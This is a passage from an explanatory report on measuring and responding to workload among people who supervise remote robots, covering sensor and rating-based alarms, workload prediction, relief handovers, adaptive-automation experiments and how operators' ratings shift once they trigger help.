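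The trackers did slightly better at detecting tiredness. Controllers who rated themselves as more fatigued tended to have their eyes closed more of the time, but the correlation was only .24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

Heart measurements look less promising for an alarm. Hagl and colleagues found no significant change in heart rate variability when controllers moved to unfamiliar sectors, although their workload ratings changed significantly. The researchers think the extra work didn't cause stress, but the measure may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference among 17 people. In Tattersall and Foord's joystick experiment, heart rate variability did follow the ratings. Lemetti and colleagues cite a review of 58 papers that found no single physiological measure reliably distinguishes levels of workload.

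Speech is easy to record from anyone who already wears a headset. The system in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* analyzes five seconds of sound at a time, updating every second. It measures how fast the person speaks, how loud and high-pitched her voice is, how much these vary, and how much of the time she talks. A neural network turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 4.

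The score measures only the workload of speaking, and it is 0 when the software detects no voice. An adviser who handles 90 requests an hour with her mouse, without speaking, would therefore score 0. The method might suit supervisors who talk to passengers or police officers, as long as the center doesn't assume that a silent supervisor has spare capacity.

### Predicting workload a few minutes ahead

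An alarm would be more useful before an overload than during it. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* describes an attempt to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead, using wearable sensors on 64 people who supervised a simulated aircraft. The table shows how well the predictions of overall workload correlated with the values they were meant to match, compared with a naive forecast that assumes workload will stay the same.

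| Time ahead | Naive forecast | Model using the last 2 minutes | Model using the last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | .54 | .59 | .68 |
| 2 minutes | .40 | .46 | .59 |
| 4 minutes | .14 | .26 | .57 |

With two minutes of data, the model barely beat the naive forecast for one or two minutes ahead. With four minutes of data, it predicted workload four minutes ahead almost as well as two minutes ahead. This is surprising because the same research found that workload at one moment was informative about later workload for only a little over two minutes.

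The experiment's design may explain it. The difficulty changed every 7.5 minutes, and each of the three possible orders included every kind of change exactly once. A model with a long enough memory could learn when a change was due and what was likely to come next. Requests from real robots don't follow a timetable, so predictions four minutes ahead will probably be less accurate in a working center than in the experiment.

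### What the models learned to predict

None of these systems learned to predict errors. Each one learned to reproduce something else:

| Source | What the model used | What it learned to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Lemetti and colleagues | Eye and head movements | Controllers' own workload ratings |
| *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* | Wearable sensors | Workload calculated from the tasks |
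| *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation* | Voice | Speech workload calculated from the tasks |
| Crutchfield and Rosenberg | A simulated controller's activities | Two observers' workload ratings |

Ahlstrom and Friedman-Berg (2005), in *Subjective workload ratings and eye movement activity measures*, predicted the number of aircraft in the sector, an outcome even further removed from errors. They found that controllers' pupils widened and their blinks got shorter as traffic increased, and they based their predictions on changes like these and other information, such as the distance to bad weather. The predictions were good, but the radar system already provides the number of aircraft.

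A model that matches workload ratings may not predict errors, even if the ratings do. Suppose a model's output correlates .8 with ratings, and ratings correlate .3 with errors. The correlation between the model's output and errors could then be anything from −.33 to .81. If the model's departures from the ratings are pure noise, it will be .24, a little lower than the .3 for the ratings themselves. It could be much lower if the model follows the part of the ratings that comes from traffic and misses the part that comes from tiredness.

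Lemetti and colleagues mention a different target, used by Gianazza, who trained software on past decisions to split or combine air traffic sectors and treated a split as a sign of high workload. The software was right about 82% of the time. A robot center could similarly train software on its managers' past decisions to send help, but the software would reproduce the managers' judgment, including their habit of overlooking quiet people who are struggling. Before relying on any of these systems, the center should include it in the silent trial and count the errors it catches, as it would for an alarm based on ratings.

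## Reducing the load or relieving the operator after an alarm

After an alarm, the center has to make the operator's job easier before she makes a mistake. Some ways of doing this take seconds and have almost no drawbacks, while others take ten minutes or more and can make things worse in the meantime.

### From delaying requests to replacing the operator

The table lists the main responses, roughly in order from fewest to most resources needed. The times are estimates for a center that has prepared each response in advance.

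| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back non-urgent requests | Seconds | Some robots wait longer | The software holds back a request that was urgent |
| Stop giving her new robots or requests | Seconds, but she keeps her current work | Colleagues get more work | Overload spreads to them |
| Slow the robots or stop them safely | Seconds to a few minutes | Late trips or deliveries | Stopped robots block a road or need help to restart |
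| Let the robots decide more for themselves | Seconds | Engineering and testing beforehand | Nobody catches some of the robots' mistakes |
| Add a second person | A few minutes | Wages for someone kept free | Each person thinks the other is dealing with a problem |
| Replace the operator | Ten minutes or more | Wages and a handover | For a while, neither person fully understands the situation |

Holding back requests can stop a queue from growing but still leave the operator almost as busy. In the example at the start, 120 requests an hour reach an operator who can answer 90. If the center holds back the 30% that can wait, 84 an hour remain, which she can just handle. After half an hour, 18 requests are on hold, and she needs 27 minutes to clear them once arrivals fall back to 50 an hour. But at 84 requests an hour she still works almost without a pause. To get her down to 63, the limit under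 EUROCONTROL's 70% rule, the center would have to hold back nearly half of the requests.

Operators can pass work to colleagues only if at least one is free, as Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024) point out in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*. They describe a calculation by Goodall in which fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers because each vehicle would rarely need help. These operators could cope only if the vehicles seldom needed help at the same time, and Grabbe and colleagues warn that severe weather can affect many vehicles at once.

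When a problem hits a whole city, the center shouldn't wait for high ratings. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds of trigger for automatic help: critical events, the operator's performance, her physiological signals, a model of her workload, and combinations of these. A power cut could count as a critical event and bring in extra staff before anyone is overloaded. But event-based triggers only work if someone has foreseen the event, and they take no account of how the operator is coping.

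Slowing the robots reduces how often they need help. If they run into a fixed number of problems per mile, halving their speed halves the number of new requests per hour. Stopping them reduces the load faster but is only safe in the right place. Grabbe and colleagues mention reports that Cruise robotaxis stopped at San Francisco intersections and blocked traffic until a person helped. The operator's screen should show that a stop is deliberate, since people in Bogg and Birrell's experiment often intervened when a car stopped without explanation.

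Robots given more autonomy might, for example, cross dark traffic signals without asking for confirmation. This removes many requests at once, but it also removes the human check in unusual conditions, when the robots may need it most. Engineers should therefore decide beforehand which confirmations a robot can skip. If robots skip too many, the operator may have too little to do.

### Why relief can make a peak worse

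Replacing an operator is slow because she has to brief her replacement while the robots still need attention. Suppose she watches 12 delivery robots near a stadium. A match ends at 9:00 p.m., and the crowd blocks the sidewalks for 20 minutes. The center asks for ISA ratings every five minutes and sends a relief after two high ratings in a row:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The match ends and robots start to get stuck |
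| 9:05 | The operator presses 4 |
| 9:10 | She presses 4 again and the alarm sounds |
| 9:12 | The manager has checked the alarm and called a colleague |
| 9:15 | The colleague reaches the desk and the briefing starts |
| 9:20 | The briefing ends, and so does the rush |
| 9:25 | The colleague has looked at every robot's camera view and can keep up |

The briefing takes five minutes because the operator spends 25 seconds on each robot. In that time she could have solved seven problems at 40 seconds each. Her colleague can't work at full speed until five minutes after the rush has ended, so relieving her only took attention away from the robots when they most needed it. The center would have done better to stop half the robots at 9:10 and, if the operator was tired, relieve her after the rush.

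Without a briefing, the colleague might restart a robot that the operator had deliberately told to wait. In the American error records described earlier, poor briefings contributed to a larger share of errors in the heaviest traffic than in the lightest, though there were few cases. It is better to save time by having software list each robot's status and current instructions. If the operator then has to explain only three of the twelve robots, the briefing takes 75 seconds.

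Relief makes more sense when the cause of the overload will last. If a storm is due to continue until midnight, almost three hours with a rested operator may justify ten minutes of weaker supervision during the handover. Relief is also the right response when the operator is ill or exhausted, however short the peak. In either case, the center should hold back requests during the handover, and the two operators should say aloud when control passes between them.

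Advisers who take requests from a general pool are much easier to relieve. The adviser finishes her current request, and the next one goes to someone else, who needs no briefing. The exception is a long case, such as watching a vehicle with a faulty sensor until it reaches a stopping place.

### Experiments with automatic help

Researchers have tested help that switches on when a person seems overloaded, but none of the experiments described here used workload ratings to switch it on.

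Parasuraman and his coauthors had participants supervise an aircraft and a ground robot on a simulated reconnaissance mission while answering messages and, as a test of attention, watching for icons that moved on a map. Some had no help, and others had software that always identified targets for them. In a third condition, the same software switched on only when the person's detection of map changes fell below a threshold. Both kinds of help improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload. Change detection improved and workload fell significantly more when help depended on performance, even though constant help took over more of the work. The researchers used change detection both to trigger the help and to judge its success, so the result may not apply to other kinds of error.

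Physiological triggers have given less clear results. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, had 62 students watch a map for changes, sometimes while also looking for armed people in a robot's video feed. Sensors recorded their brain activity, blood flow, heartbeats and eye movements. If the readings showed high workload for long enough, the computer beeped at every change on the map for the rest of the session. Students who had not triggered the beeps after ten minutes got them anyway for the last five.

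The 15 students who triggered the beeps identified 39% of changes correctly before and 56% during them when they had two tasks to do, a gain of 17 percentage points. The other 47 gained 8 points, from 44% to 52%. More than half of the difference between these gains comes from the first group's lower starting point, so those students may have had more room to improve. Teo and colleagues also report 68% for 43 of the 47 students during the beeps, which is impossible if all 47 averaged 52%. The 68% is probably a copying error, since the same figure appears for the easier session, but if it were correct, it would reverse the finding.

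The beeps also led both groups to misjudge more often what kind of change had happened. The trigger did not go off for some people who could have used help. Among the 43 students who never set it off, adding the second task cut correct identifications from 65% to 44%.

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, tested a faster system. They used a version of the NASA multitasking program with its screens spread around a room, so that people had to walk between tasks. Sensors and software estimated workload every five seconds. After three overload estimates in a row, or when a model predicted poor performance a minute ahead, the system automated the tasks the person was not working on. It could also change how people did a task, for example by letting them answer radio messages by voice instead of with a mouse. Ten people worked without the system and eight worked with it. These are the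 results from the overload periods:

| | No help | Automation only | Changed interaction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning lights and gauges reset in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel levels in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Tracking error in pixels (lower is better) | 200 | 116 | 113 | 126 |

Every kind of help improved monitoring and tracking, but people who got both kinds managed the fuel worse than people with no help. This could be due to chance, since only four people tried each single kind of help. The software treated every spoken radio answer as correct, so the experiment could not detect mistakes in them.

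Heard and colleagues collected workload ratings during the task as an outcome measure. In the overload periods, these averaged 15.2 with the system and 18.7 without it, on a scale from 6 to 30. The NASA-TLX scores at the end were almost identical (60.2 and 60.0). A center could likewise use ratings to check whether its response has made the work easier, even if something else triggers that response.

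Sensors can also trigger help much sooner than ratings. Three sensor estimates take about 15 seconds, while two high ISA ratings at five-minute intervals take five to ten minutes from the start of an overload. Even so, *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* argues that a system which only estimates current workload responds after performance has dropped.

None of these experiments shows whether the timing of the help mattered. Researchers could test this by pairing participants and giving both the same help whenever one person's readings triggered it. If both improved equally, timing the help to a person's own readings would have had no added benefit.

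### Automatic help or help on request

The main argument for automatic help is that an overloaded person may not ask for it. Teo and colleagues suggest that she may be too busy to explain what she needs, or too absorbed in the task to notice the overload. She may also worry about looking incapable. A workload prompt makes asking easier, since she only has to press a key, but it doesn't solve the other problems.

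The argument for letting the operator decide is that she knows what she is in the middle of doing. Software might take over a robot just as she is about to free it, and she would then have to work out what had changed.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared automatic switching with a compromise in which software suggests help and the person decides. Twenty-four Army aviators worked four ten-minute sessions on another version of the NASA program. The software calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. In two sessions, it handed tasks to the automation and back without asking. In the other two, a colored switch suggested each change. Half the sessions also had a panel that displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds for help. From time to time the screen froze and the aviators answered questions about the situation:

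| | Automatic, no panel | Aviator decides, no panel | Automatic, with panel | Aviator decides, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on understanding the situation | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
| Score on what was on the screen | 62% | 51% | 66% | 60% |
| Communications score (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Aviators understood the situation and handled communications better when they made the decision. But one question used to measure understanding asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember this more easily if they pressed the switches themselves. The aviators did worse in that case on questions about what was on the screen. Their workload ratings, which they gave every 30 seconds, did not differ significantly.

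In the study by Vogl and colleagues, aviators with the panel scored on average more than twice as high on questions about what would happen next, and their multitasking scores were better. These results seem to contradict the study's conclusion that the panel raised workload and made people worse at anticipating events. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel by default because of that conclusion. A center that wants to show operators why help is coming should test such a panel itself.

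A center could combine the two approaches by having the software suggest help and then go ahead if the operator doesn't answer within 20 seconds. This would let operators decide when they have time, while still helping those too busy to reply. These experiments did not test this. The software needn't ask about changes that hardly affect the operator's current work, such as sending new requests to a colleague. It should ask before taking away a robot she is helping, unless she has stopped responding.

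Maior and colleagues proposed the gentler approach of showing people their measured workload so they could adjust how they worked. This suits operators who can refuse or postpone requests, as Stein's controllers could refuse aircraft. An adviser who has to take the next request can adjust only by spending less time on each one, and the center doesn't want her to skip checks.

Help that keeps switching on and off adds work, because the operator has to keep checking which tasks are hers. Heard and colleagues cite research on this "yo-yo effect". To limit it, their system started automating tasks only after three overload estimates in a row and stopped only after three underload estimates in a row. It started sooner if predicted performance fell below 0.70, and stopped sooner if the prediction rose above 0.85. Heard and colleagues also warn against reacting too slowly, since a system that adjusts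 its help only every five minutes can leave someone overloaded for that long.

Ratings make it harder to decide when to end the help, because they describe the workload with the help in place. Suppose a center sends half of an operator's requests elsewhere when she presses 4 and returns them when she presses 2. She presses 2 because the help is working, gets all her requests back, and is soon pressing 4 again. The center should wait until fewer requests are arriving and then return the work gradually.

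### When ratings have consequences

In all these experiments, a workload rating changed nothing for the person who gave it. On a live shift, if an operator presses 4, her work might go to a colleague, a manager might come to her desk, or her shift might end early. She might press 3 instead because she doesn't want to look weak or burden her colleagues, or because she earns a bonus for each request she answers. She might also press 4 when she is coping, because she wants a break or wants to hand off a difficult robot.

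None of the research described so far measured how ratings change once they trigger help. Lemetti and colleagues suspected that some controllers underreported their workload even in a simulator, where a high rating cost them nothing. The problem is probably worse on a live shift, but a center can find out by comparing ratings from its silent trial with ratings given after the alarms go live. It should compare periods with similar numbers of requests and leave out any in which help was already in place. Suppose it finds this:

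| ISA rating | Silent trial | Live alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 47% |
| 4 | 16% | 5% |
| 5 | 4% | 3% |

Nearly all the missing 4s have become 3s, just below the level that sets off the alarm. This suggests that operators are avoiding the alarm, since easier work would probably have produced more 2s as well. If the response delay for a 3 is now as long as it used to be for a 4, many of those 3s are probably for workloads that operators would previously have rated 4.

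A rise in 4s is harder to interpret. Some operators may be exaggerating, but others may have hidden their overload until they learned that a high rating brought help. A manager who accuses operators of exaggerating will teach everyone to press 3. A modest first response is better because it reduces the reward for exaggerating. Holding back a few unimportant requests helps an overloaded operator but is little reward for one who wants a break.

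Operators also need to know who will see their ratings. A live alarm can't hide the operator's identity behind a code number, as Stein did, but most people in the company have no need to see her name:

| Who | What they can see | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | All her own ratings | As long as the center keeps them |
| The shift manager | Current alarms, with names | Until the end of the shift |
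| Analysts testing the alarm | Ratings and errors under code numbers | Until the test is finished |
| Anyone who decides pay, promotion or discipline | No individual ratings | Never |

Code numbers alone do little to protect the records in a small center, because an analyst with the shift schedule and the exact time of each rating can easily work out who gave it. The center should remove exact times after matching ratings with errors, and keep the list that links code numbers to names away from the analysts.

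The rule in the last row of the table is difficult to enforce if the shift manager also writes performance reviews, because she will remember who kept setting off the alarm. Software could handle the easy responses without notifying her, or a coordinator with no say over pay could receive the alarms. The center should also make sure operators don't lose pay or bonuses when it takes work away from them.

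A written rule should forbid managers from using ratings to discipline anyone. If an operator makes a serious mistake, the center can still investigate it using the request log and video. If an operator often presses 4 in ordinary conditions, someone should ask whether she needs training, different hours or better software. But the center shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court or accident investigator may be able to demand the records.

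Operators should also have a way to ask for relief that doesn't depend on their workload ratings, like May Mobility's fatigue reports. An operator who feels ill on a quiet night could then get relief without falsely rating her workload a 5.
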